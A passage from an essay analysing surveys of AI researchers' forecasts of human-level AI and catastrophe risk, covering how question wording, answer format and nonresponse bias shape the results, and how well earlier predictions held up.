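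Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents also answer different questions before FAOL. They first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they think of an occupation that will be among the last to go, and date that as well. When they are next asked about all occupations, they can hardly give an earlier date, because full automation includes the difficult job they have just considered. People who get the HLMI question receive no such reminder and may picture an average task. This difference in the preceding questions seems the most promising explanation, though AI Impacts would have to vary the order of the questions to confirm it.

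In their preprint on the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations, based on listening to people try out the questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they imagine occupations but not when they imagine tasks. They may also think about when employers would actually replace their staff, although they are told to consider only feasibility.

The gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski published, so curve fitting did not create it. Among the people who gave a number of years, the median time to a 50 percent chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 50 percent for HLMI within 40 years and 10 percent for FAOL within 50 years.

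Even the direction in which opinion moved depends on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, but the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Someone who saw only the FAOL figures would have concluded that researchers were losing confidence in AI. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, so the recent shift toward earlier dates is much better established than either date.

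A writer can therefore quote the same survey accurately to show either that researchers roughly share Kurzweil's timetable or that they are two generations behind him. The HLMI date, 2047, is close to his date for the Singularity, while the FAOL date is 2116. The earlier date seems to get far more attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The direction of the imbalance is clear, but seven articles are too few to measure its size.

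*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts as a framing effect, meaning a difference that comes only from how a question is worded. But it uses Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. Under that definition, a gap of several decades would be unsurprising, since automating most jobs is easier than automating all of them. The gap is puzzling because the HLMI that AI Impacts asks about is at least as demanding as FAOL.

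Adamczewski's pooled median, which gives both questions equal weight, reaches 50 percent in 2073. Pooling stops people from picking whichever date suits them. But it combines answers from two groups that may have understood the subject differently, and there is no particular reason to think researchers would settle on 2073 if they considered both questions together. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

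### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI also varies the format of the answers. Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities format, in which they give the years for probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent. The others get the fixed-years format, in which they give the probabilities for set numbers of years ahead (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI). Logically, answers in both formats are points on the same curve of probability rising over time.

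In 2023, the forecast from the fixed-probabilities half reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040), and the forecast from the fixed-years half reached it in 34 years (2057). Grace and colleagues also found in 2016 and 2022 that the fixed-years format produces later dates.

Suppose one person, Eva, gives the median answer to every HLMI question. She would answer 5, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probabilities format, and 10, 30 and 50 percent in the fixed-years format. The table compares the two sets of answers, using straight lines to fill in the points she didn't give.

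| Years from now | Chance of HLMI if Eva gives years | Chance of HLMI if Eva gives probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |

Eva's 50 percent date is 20 years away in one case and 40 in the other, although she knows and believes the same things in both. She is a simplification, because the median answers to separate questions may have come from different people. Also, nobody answered in both formats, since AI Impacts gives each respondent only one format to avoid confusion.

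The effect appears in forecasts about retail salespeople as well as HLMI. About 85 percent of the respondents who gave years thought the chance of automating that job would reach 50 percent by 2043 or sooner. Among those who gave probabilities, the median for 2043 was exactly 50 percent, so only around half of them thought automation was that likely by then.

Grace and colleagues measure this effect but don't explain it. One plausible cause is that the fixed-probabilities format implies that the chance will reach 90 percent one day and leaves only the date open. Respondents who doubt this have to enter a very large number of years, while round numbers such as 5, 20 and 50 are more comfortable answers. In the fixed-years format, they can easily express doubt by writing a small percentage. That format also starts with the next ten years, when most people expect nothing drastic. A respondent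 who writes 10 percent for that period may then not raise the later answers enough.

Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities format, which yields earlier dates, while ESPAI dates combine both formats. This is another reason not to compare their 2040 date with an ESPAI date. However, the format can't explain why forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

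### What the question takes for granted

ESPAI respondents are instructed to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when they estimate the arrival date of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom set a similar condition. News reports of the dates seldom mention it. If a respondent sees a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 on this assumption, and a 10 percent chance that a great war or another disaster will stop research before then, the overall chance is only 45 percent.

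It is unlikely that the condition accounts for much of the gap between tasks and occupations. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the original method puts the chance of FAOL at just 20 percent in 2051, four years after HLMI has reached 50 percent. Suppose that the condition made the whole difference, and call the probability of a disruption that prevents automation by then *d*. Then

(1 − *d*) × 0.5 = 0.2,

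which makes *d* 60 percent. Few researchers can have thought it more likely than not that science would break down so badly within three decades. At Nielsen's few percent for a major setback within the century, the condition would hardly change the forecast.

The instruction to assume no "major negative disruption" matters more for what a date means. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a treaty that halted AI research would count as one. A critic who expects governments to ban the technology, but who counts a ban as a disruption, could honestly answer 2047. Her answer would show that she thinks researchers could build such machines by then if nobody stopped them, even if she doesn't expect the machines to exist.

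ESPAI's format also has no option for "never", though some respondents apparently tried to give that answer. Those who received the fixed-probabilities version of the FAOL question gave a median of 70 years for a 50 percent chance, but a mean of about 784,000 years. A few people must have entered enormous numbers, which may have been a joke or the only way they found to reject the premise.

How a doubter appears in the results depends on which answers a survey allows. Felix, another invented respondent, thinks there is a 40 percent chance that machines will ever match people, including a 10 percent chance within 40 years.

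| What the survey allows | What Felix answers | How a reader might describe him |
|---|---|---|
| One period, or "never" | Never | Denies the event |
| Years for 10, 50 and 90 percent, or "never" | 40 years, never, never | Grants a small chance |
| Years for 10, 50 and 90 percent, without "never" | 40 years, then two huge numbers | Expects it in the very distant future |
| A probability for the next 40 years | 10% | Doubts that it will come soon |

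Only the second row records both that Felix grants a real possibility and that he doesn't expect the event.

### One poll and two opposite headlines

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence and included "never" as a possible answer. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 percent.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
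| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review as *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He was responding to alarming headlines about killer AI and traced much of the alarm to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He objected that Bostrom relied mainly on opinion surveys to estimate when human-level machines would arrive, and offered his own poll as a better one.

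The poll supports Etzioni if the last two rows are combined, since 92.5 percent of the fellows did not expect superintelligence within 25 years. But the second and third rows together show that 75 percent expected it to arrive at some time. Both totals include the 54 people in the third row, who answered "more than 25 years". That answer covers every date from 2041 onward, so it groups a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 with one who expected it in the year 3000. A fellow who expected it in the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil expects the Singularity, would have counted as one of Etzioni's sceptics.

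Allan Dafoe, who studies AI policy, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the book was influential because of its explanation of the danger, not its survey data, and that Etzioni had missed this. They also criticised how he designed and interpreted his poll. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, they compared his results in detail with those of Müller and Bostrom and found the two similar. The institute was not neutral, since Bostrom and Dafoe were both affiliated with it, but the comparison is easy to check.

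Someone who held the median views in Müller and Bostrom's survey would have seen an even chance of human-level machines by about 2040, and only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. In 2016, that person would have had little reason to expect superintelligence by 2041 and would have chosen "more than 25 years", as most of the fellows did. Etzioni's main result is therefore what we would expect if the fellows agreed with the survey he was using them to refute.

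The surveys differ more in their share of "never" answers. A quarter of the fellows (20 of 80) ruled out superintelligence, whereas only 4.1 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that human-level machines would never become more likely than not. The questions were about different events, and Etzioni's format would have counted a doubter like Felix as a flat denier. Still, those 20 fellows chose "never" when they could have chosen a very late date. Anyone who cites the other 75 percent as proof that experts accept the event should also cite the 20 who ruled it out.

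The headline was also weak because it described a threat, when the poll was about dates. Etzioni later wrote a constructive response and an apology, which the editors added to the end of Dafoe and Russell's article.

### A forecast of other people's votes

An unusual question in the first wave of LEAP led to a more recent mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a working day. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario is in between. Panelists then forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress.

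On average, experts forecast that the rapid scenario would get 23 percent of the vote. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported this as a 23 percent chance that the world would be closest to that scenario. But an expected share of the vote is different from the probability that the scenario will be true. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that she will win.

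Two invented panelists show how far apart the numbers can be. Greta thinks there is a 10 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15 percent to choose "rapid" anyway, because they are easily impressed. The share she should forecast is

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5 percent.

Hugo thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rapid progress, but he regards the panel as cautious. He expects 70 percent to choose "rapid" if it happens and 3 percent if it doesn't:

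0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 3 = 23.1 percent.

Hugo and Greta would both write down 23, even though Hugo thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Greta does. A panelist's forecast share is certain to equal the probability they assign only if they expect everyone on the panel to judge correctly.

Readers pointed out that the report had confused a share of panelists with a probability, and the institute accepted the criticism and changed the text. A comment under the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks that 23 percent of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The new text describes the question accurately, but nobody knows how many panelists understood what they had to forecast. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. Since the institute confused the two in its own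 report, some panelists probably did too, in which case the 23 percent mixes answers to two different questions.

The institute asked panelists to forecast the panel's vote because it wants to measure their accuracy. In 2030 people may still dispute whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can compare each forecast with the count of votes. The drawback is that the forecast combines a panelist's view of AI with her view of her colleagues. The institute could address this by asking first for her own probability and then for her forecast of the vote. LEAP's later question about AGI also depends on the panel's verdict, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, which at least avoids confusing shares with probabilities.

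The scenarios create another difficulty, because panelists had to divide everyone among the three, with no option for "less progress than any of these". Some critics thought that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that other people believed the slow scenario had already come true. A vote for "slow" could therefore come from someone who expects almost nothing to change by 2030, or from someone who thinks AI has already got that far.

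Murphy and colleagues conclude more broadly that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict, and that conclusion does not depend on this one question out of 18. But the 23 percent was among the few figures in the report that covered AI progress as a whole, so it was especially likely to be quoted without its explanation.

### Percentages and long odds

The largest effect concerns the risk of human extinction. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates who answered with a percentage gave a median estimate of 5 percent, or 1 in 20. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, so the second format lowered the estimate by a factor of 750,000.

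The percentage format encourages whole numbers, and someone who means "very unlikely" has to write a decimal or a zero to go below 1%. The second format makes tiny numbers easy to write, but its examples also suggest that the researchers want tiny numbers. Neither median looks like a considered belief. Taken literally, the lower one means that the end of humanity is fifty times less likely than the lightning death in the example.

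If AI researchers are equally easy to sway, the 5 and 10 percent medians for catastrophe in ESPAI mean very little. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people who wanted to express a tiny chance in whole numbers would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or much more, and those answers can't all be clumsy attempts to express one in a million. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, even though they had probably seen examples of rare events.

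These are good reasons to doubt that people who answer "5 percent" mean one in a million. They are weaker reasons to doubt that people often mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it". Someone who uses the number this way might just as readily answer 1 percent or 10 percent.

AI Impacts has tested three wordings of its own question by giving each respondent one of them. The results for 2023 were as follows.

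| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers to the three versions are close to one another. They were close again in 2024, when the mean was 18.3 percent for the first version and 18.2 percent for all three together, according to Portfolio. In the table, the second version got slightly higher answers than the first. It should have got lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Perhaps a definite cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, but with samples of this size, a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance. The third version adds a time limit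 and got lower answers, as expected.

This agreement shows that moderate changes to the event hardly alter the estimate. It isn't evidence about the effect seen among the college graduates, because all three versions ask for a percentage. To test for that effect, AI Impacts would have to give some respondents the "1 in X" format, with and without the lightning.

### The word "Singularity"

None of this measures the effect of the word "Singularity". Müller and Bostrom deliberately kept it out of their questions. ESPAI respondents who judged the argument for an intelligence explosion read a description of the feedback loop that used neither "intelligence explosion" nor "Singularity". Omitting the terms was sensible for research about the events, but it means that no comparison group answered the same questions with the word "Singularity" included.

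The remaining evidence is indirect. IEEE Spectrum named the Singularity in its 2008 question but not in its main question of 2017. The event asked about and the panelists also changed, so comparing the answers can't isolate the effect of the name. Field's interviews are slightly more direct evidence, since two of the researchers disliked the term "intelligence explosion", but it is unclear whether plainer wording would have changed any researcher's probability estimates.

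Whether the name "Singularity" changes critics' answers matters more to the supporters' claim than any other effect of wording. If critics reject the name but accept the events when they are described neutrally, the supporters are right about those critics. If the answers stay the same without the name, the disagreement is about the events themselves.

A simple experiment could settle this. Half of the respondents would read a neutral description of machines that improve themselves ever faster. The other half would read the same description plus a sentence saying that some writers call this the Singularity. A researcher would need about 390 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. That is more than the roughly 300 who answered each of ESPAI's 2023 questions about an intelligence explosion, but a survey with 2,778 respondents could easily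 include that many.

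## Who answers, and how accurate their forecasts have been

Even that experiment would describe only the people who took part. About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey did not answer, and many of the critics quoted earlier would not have been invited. Using a survey to describe what critics believe therefore requires knowing whom the organisers invited, who replied, and how different the others might be.

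### Who got an invitation

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Müller and Bostrom | Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| Müller and Bostrom | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
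| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | about 20,000 | 2,778 | about 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers found through papers, workshops and contacts | 182 | 25 | 14% |

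For ESPAI, AI Impacts writes to every author at its chosen venues whose address it can find. This stops the organisers from favouring people whose opinions they already know, but it also restricts the survey to one profession. Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the journalist John Horgan would not normally publish at a machine-learning conference. Even if every invited author had replied, ESPAI would describe AI researchers in general, who include enthusiasts, critics and people who have never thought about the Singularity.

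Müller and Bostrom reached philosophical critics. They also had personal ties to two of the four groups they surveyed, because they had organised or hosted the conferences those groups attended. They note that people in these two groups knew who was asking, while most of the Greek researchers and highly cited authors probably did not. That may explain why the conference groups replied much more often, although the Greek researchers were asked through a mailing list, which is easier to ignore than a personal email.

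Hubert Dreyfus, the keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures. The invitation letter to the most cited authors included a special appeal for replies from people who found the exercise futile. So the survey with the best coverage of philosophical critics lacks the most famous one, who declined because of his opinions.

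The Forecasting Research Institute individually invites AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters to join its LEAP panel. The results therefore depend on whom the institute considers an expert, but it can check over the years which panelists were right.

ESPAI's response rate has halved since 2016, while its invitation list has grown about twelvefold. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10 percent. The University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a response rate of 4 percent. ESPAI's rate is therefore similar to those of other large surveys, but the people who reply may still differ from those who don't.

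According to Portfolio, AI Impacts removed responses to the 2024 round from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 of the 2,052 responses. If such mistakes were equally common among people who did not reply, the response rate among the people it meant to invite was still about 10 percent.

### How far apart the groups were

The four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave similar median dates for HLMI, from 2040 to 2050. They agreed much less about how it would affect humanity. The table shows the average probability each group gave to each outcome, assuming HLMI will exist.

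| Long-run effect on humanity | Philosophy and theory | AGI conferences | Greek association | Most cited authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good or good on balance | 41% | 53% | 61% | 60% |
| More or less neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Bad on balance | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad, an existential catastrophe | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

The people committed to building general intelligence gave catastrophe about three times the probability that the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The two conference groups gave roughly that estimate, but the two more technical groups put the chance at about one in five. The conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, so the summary mostly reflects their view.

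Where researchers had studied made an even bigger difference to their dates in the first ESPAI round. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports an aggregate forecast of HLMI in 30 years (2046) from researchers who had studied in Asia, and in 74 years (2090) from those who had studied in North America. A survey of only the first group would have seemed to confirm Kurzweil's timetable, whereas the second group's forecast implies that it is more than four decades too early.

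Nobody has a good explanation for this gap. The two groups publish at the same conferences and presumably read much of the same research, so they are unlikely to differ much in what they know about machines. They may have interpreted "every task" differently, or they may differ in general confidence about technology.

AI researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. In 2016, more than half of those asked guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. This is a good reason to distrust remarks about what the field thinks. The AI researcher in Scroll.in said that many colleagues shared his doubts, while Geoffrey Hinton said that many leading researchers had come to believe an explosion would happen soon. Both may be describing the people they talk to.

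### The worst case

Suppose a tenth of the people invited to a survey answer it, and half of those say they hold some view. Then 5 percent of everyone invited have said they hold the view, 5 percent have said they don't, and the views of the other 90 percent are unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 5 percent, if none of that 90 percent hold the view, to 95 percent, if all of them do.

In general, if a fraction *r* of those invited respond, and a fraction *p* of the respondents hold the view, the true share lies between

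*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

The distance between the two limits is 1 − *r*, regardless of how many people the survey includes. Inviting 200,000 people rather than 20,000 would not narrow it if only a tenth replied in either case.

This calculation gives very wide limits for the surveys' main findings. In 2023, 53 percent of the respondents who judged the argument for an intelligence explosion gave it about an even chance or better. With a response rate of 15 percent, the share among everyone invited could be from 8 to 93 percent. Only seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents said that HLMI would never become more likely than not, but about 549 people had been invited, so as many as 70 percent of those invited could have held that opinion.

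The limits are more useful where the response rate was higher. Müller and Bostrom invited 88 people from the philosophy conference, and 43 responded. At least 36 of the 43 expected the chance of HLMI to reach 50 percent one day. Even if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, a large minority held this view: at least 36 of the 88 people invited, or about 41 percent.

The worst case is also very unlikely. For the true share to be 5 percent in the first example, everyone who held the view would have to answer, along with only about one in nineteen of the others. But even with milder differences in response rates, an evenly divided sample could come from a population in which a clear majority doesn't hold the view. The true odds equal the odds among respondents divided by the ratio of the two groups' response rates. If half of the respondents hold a view, the odds among them are 1 to 1. If people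 who hold it are twice as likely to respond, the true odds are 1 to 2, which is a share of 33 percent. If they are three times as likely, the true share is 25 percent.

### Tests for participation bias

The most direct way to test whether people who ignored the survey hold different views is to persuade some of them to answer. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Only three did. The published comparisons imply that the two highly cited authors gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by around 2025 and a 90 percent chance by around 2030, far earlier than their group. The participant from the philosophy conference didn't expect the chance to reach 90 percent until the 2240s. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that people who hadn't responded expected HLMI later, but they acknowledge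 that three answers can't settle the question. The 25 who still didn't answer may have had the strongest objections.

AI Impacts mostly tried to prevent the bias. It offered respondents $50, sent many reminders, and described the topic of the 2023 survey only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Around 15 percent of those who looked at the questions, roughly 500 people, left without answering any. They were a small share of the roughly 17,000 people who did not take part, most of whom never saw a question.

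This is good evidence that few people quit the survey in anger at questions about human extinction, but weaker evidence that few declined it because they disbelieved in the Singularity's events. Although the invitation deliberately left out the subject of risk, it said the survey was about the future of AI, so researchers who shared Dreyfus's contempt for such speculation knew enough to decline.

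AI Impacts also looked up public details about many of the people who had not responded. Grace and colleagues found that most groups took part at similar rates, but women responded at about 66 percent of the average rate and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84 percent. Such differences have little effect on the results unless the groups are large and disagree strongly. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers invited, so their low response rate reduced their share of the sample by three or four percentage points. If they differed from men by 20 points on some question, the error in the total would be less than one point. The low response rate among people educated in Asia probably made the HLMI forecast slightly too late, since that group expects HLMI sooner.

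However, these comparisons can only reveal biases related to traits AI Impacts could look up, such as gender or education. People who share those traits can still feel differently about an email on the future of AI, which could affect whether they respond.

A better check is to compare respondents by how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, which AI Impacts asked them. Those who had thought about it only a little, or hardly at all, gave the same 5 percent median for catastrophe as the whole sample. Enthusiasm for AI safety therefore doesn't explain that number. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs.

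We can also use the 10.3 percent to test the intelligence explosion result. If all of these people gave the argument at least an even chance, removing them from the sample would lower the share who did from 53 percent to about 48 percent.

Some people may also decline to respond because they dislike the subject. In 2024, AI Impacts sent people who had not responded a link where they could give a reason. Out of many thousands, twelve did, and two of them mentioned not wanting to contribute to the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. A tiny informal poll that AI Impacts mentions suggested that opinions might explain about 10 percent of refusals. If a tenth of those who did not respond in 2023 rejected the argument completely, and the rest resembled the respondents, the 53 percent would again fall to about 48 percent. Applying both corrections gives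 about 44 percent.

A plausible amount of bias could turn a slim majority into a minority, but it would not reduce the share to anything near 8 percent. The estimate depends on the assumption that most people who ignored the survey were just busy. AI Impacts suggests checking this by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents have different opinions.

### The missing company researchers

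According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think their sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts invited people who had published papers at the six venues in 2023, and these companies have been publishing less and less there. Researchers whose employers keep their work secret are never invited, so reminders and payments can't correct the shortage.

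The company researchers Field interviewed were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated research. If they are typical, including more company researchers in the sample would make the forecast dates earlier and increase support for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Their effect on the answers about catastrophe is less obvious, because some took their jobs expecting AI to do a great deal of good and others out of worry about it.

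The effect on the totals is probably small. Suppose staff of these companies make up 5 percent of all AI researchers but only 1 percent of the sample, and 80 percent of them accept the argument for an explosion, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. Including them in the right proportion would raise the total from 50.3 to 51.5 percent. Their underrepresentation matters much more to a reader who wants to know what the best-informed people think, because a survey that counts every author equally gives a company researcher who has seen unreleased systems the same weight as a doctoral student with one paper on image compression.

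The age of the answers may matter more than who gave them, since any change of mind after December 2024 is missing.

### How earlier predictions turned out

The supporters' claim is about what critics believe, so it could be true even if every critic is wrong. Accuracy matters when supporters also treat the critics' agreement as a reason to expect the Singularity.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that expert predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. If expertise helped, we would expect experts to agree with each other more than amateurs do. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Müller and Bostrom say that their own survey measured what experts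 perceive and could not provide well-founded predictions.

But most of the 95 predicted dates had not yet arrived when Armstrong and Sotala examined them, so they could not show that all of the predictions were wrong. Their collection also includes only published predictions, and a researcher who expects human-level AI in 200 years has little reason to publish one.

Some of the forecasts in the oldest polls can now be checked. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, 18 of the 62 recorded answers gave twenty years or less, and those forecasts had failed by 1992. Another 19 gave fifty years, a period that ended in 2022. At the Dartmouth conference in 2006, six of the 123 voters expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within ten years, and they were wrong. I. J. Good was also wrong in thinking that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not in the twentieth century.

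Until human-level AI arrives, a list of failed predictions will contain mostly optimistic ones, because the earliest dates are tested first. Someone who said "more than fifty years" in 2006 can be proved wrong only if it arrives by 2056, and someone who said "never" only if it arrives at all. Such a list therefore doesn't show whether the sceptics' reasons were good.

### How ESPAI's milestones turned out

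Forecasts about narrower tasks can be checked sooner. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 such tasks, ranging from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that they expected AI to translate languages by 2024 and write high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do both reasonably well by 2023, so the predicted dates were a little too late.

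The researchers' forecasts for two other milestones were much further off, one too late and the other too early. They gave machines an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, by around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. The researchers also thought a machine would probably fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

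It is hard to judge whether many of the milestones have been met, because AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could choose to build a system for it and succeed within a year. If no laboratory tries to build a two-legged robot that beats human runners in a street race, we can only guess whether one could have.

A single forecast given as a probability is also hard to judge. In 2016 the median respondent gave truck driving an even chance of automation within ten years. If trucks still need drivers at the end of 2026, that won't prove the forecast wrong, because an even chance allows for either result. To judge such forecasts, a researcher has to collect many of them and check whether about half come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of forecasts with known results as one of the field's main weaknesses.

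In the most relevant forecast, about their own job, respondents who gave probabilities put the median chance of automating AI researchers at 0 percent within ten years, 1 percent within twenty and 10 percent within fifty. The ten-year forecast has held so far, because people still direct the research even at the companies that use AI most. The twenty-year forecast runs to 2036, and after the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, few people would still put the chance as low as 1 percent.

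Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected dates of 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones moved earlier, according to the organisers' summary, which IFLScience quotes. The change shows that researchers had been surprised, or at least impressed, during those fourteen months, but not whether the new dates are more accurate.

### Fourteen percent and thirty-three percent

A recent LEAP forecast proved too low almost immediately. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best score any AI system would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed.

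The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. A reader commented that this set contained only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The best four models before it had solved one each, and three different problems in total, so by this count GPT-5.2 added two problems to those AI systems could already solve.

The comment is fair, and the numbers are small. The experts predicted 14 percent of 15 problems, or about two, and the actual result was five, so they were wrong by about three problems. If we treat the 15 as a random sample of hard problems, five correct answers are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 62 percent. The forecast was still wrong, because the panelists had to predict the best published score rather than underlying ability, which meant considering how much scores vary on a small test.

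The institute had also found earlier in 2025 that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding long texts. But all of these are tests of the kind that companies train their models to pass. An expert who underestimates progress on them may also expect HLMI too late, or may be right that exam results are weak evidence of whether a model can do every task in the economy.

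### Builders and forecasters

Critics of expert surveys often argue that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress. People get better at forecasting when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. AI researchers quickly learn whether a program works, but they have to wait decades to learn whether a thirty-year forecast was right. Progress also depends on investment, chip supply and politics, which a specialist in machine translation may understand no better than anyone else.

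The surveys provide some support for this. Asking for a probability instead of a year changed the date by 17 years, which wouldn't happen if researchers had settled forecasts. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi complains that the probabilities in the 2023 results are inconsistent. He argues that machines able to do everything better than people, with a completely different design, would already be vastly better at many things, so a 10 percent chance of vastly better machines two years later makes no sense to him. His objection is a little too strong, since a machine could be only slightly better than people at everything, though it is hard to imagine how engineers would produce one.

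Even people who follow AI closely can be surprised by what a system does next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how language models had not improved gradually at adding large numbers as they got bigger, but suddenly became much better at it when users told them to work step by step. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are not very reliable, and that the wide spread of answers means most individuals must be fairly inaccurate. It defends surveying them for two reasons. First, governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated assumptions of whoever is in charge. Second, even if every forecast in a survey is wrong, the survey can disprove the claim people used to make that nobody who works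 on AI worries about it.

The average can be accurate even when the answers vary widely. If one person guesses that a jar holds 400 beans and another guesses 1,600, both may be far off while their average of 1,000 is close. This works only if people err in different directions, and almost all the 2016 respondents seem to have made the same mistake about mathematics.

Superforecasters also haven't shown that they can do much better on this subject, and they mispredicted the same benchmarks as the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups usually expect similar progress, and that where they differ, experts tend to expect more. If AI systems keep beating the forecasts, the experts will have been less wrong. Skill at predicting elections and wars over the next year may not carry over to a technology with few precedents, and no one has yet had time to build a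 track record on thirty-year forecasts.

### When agreement counts as evidence

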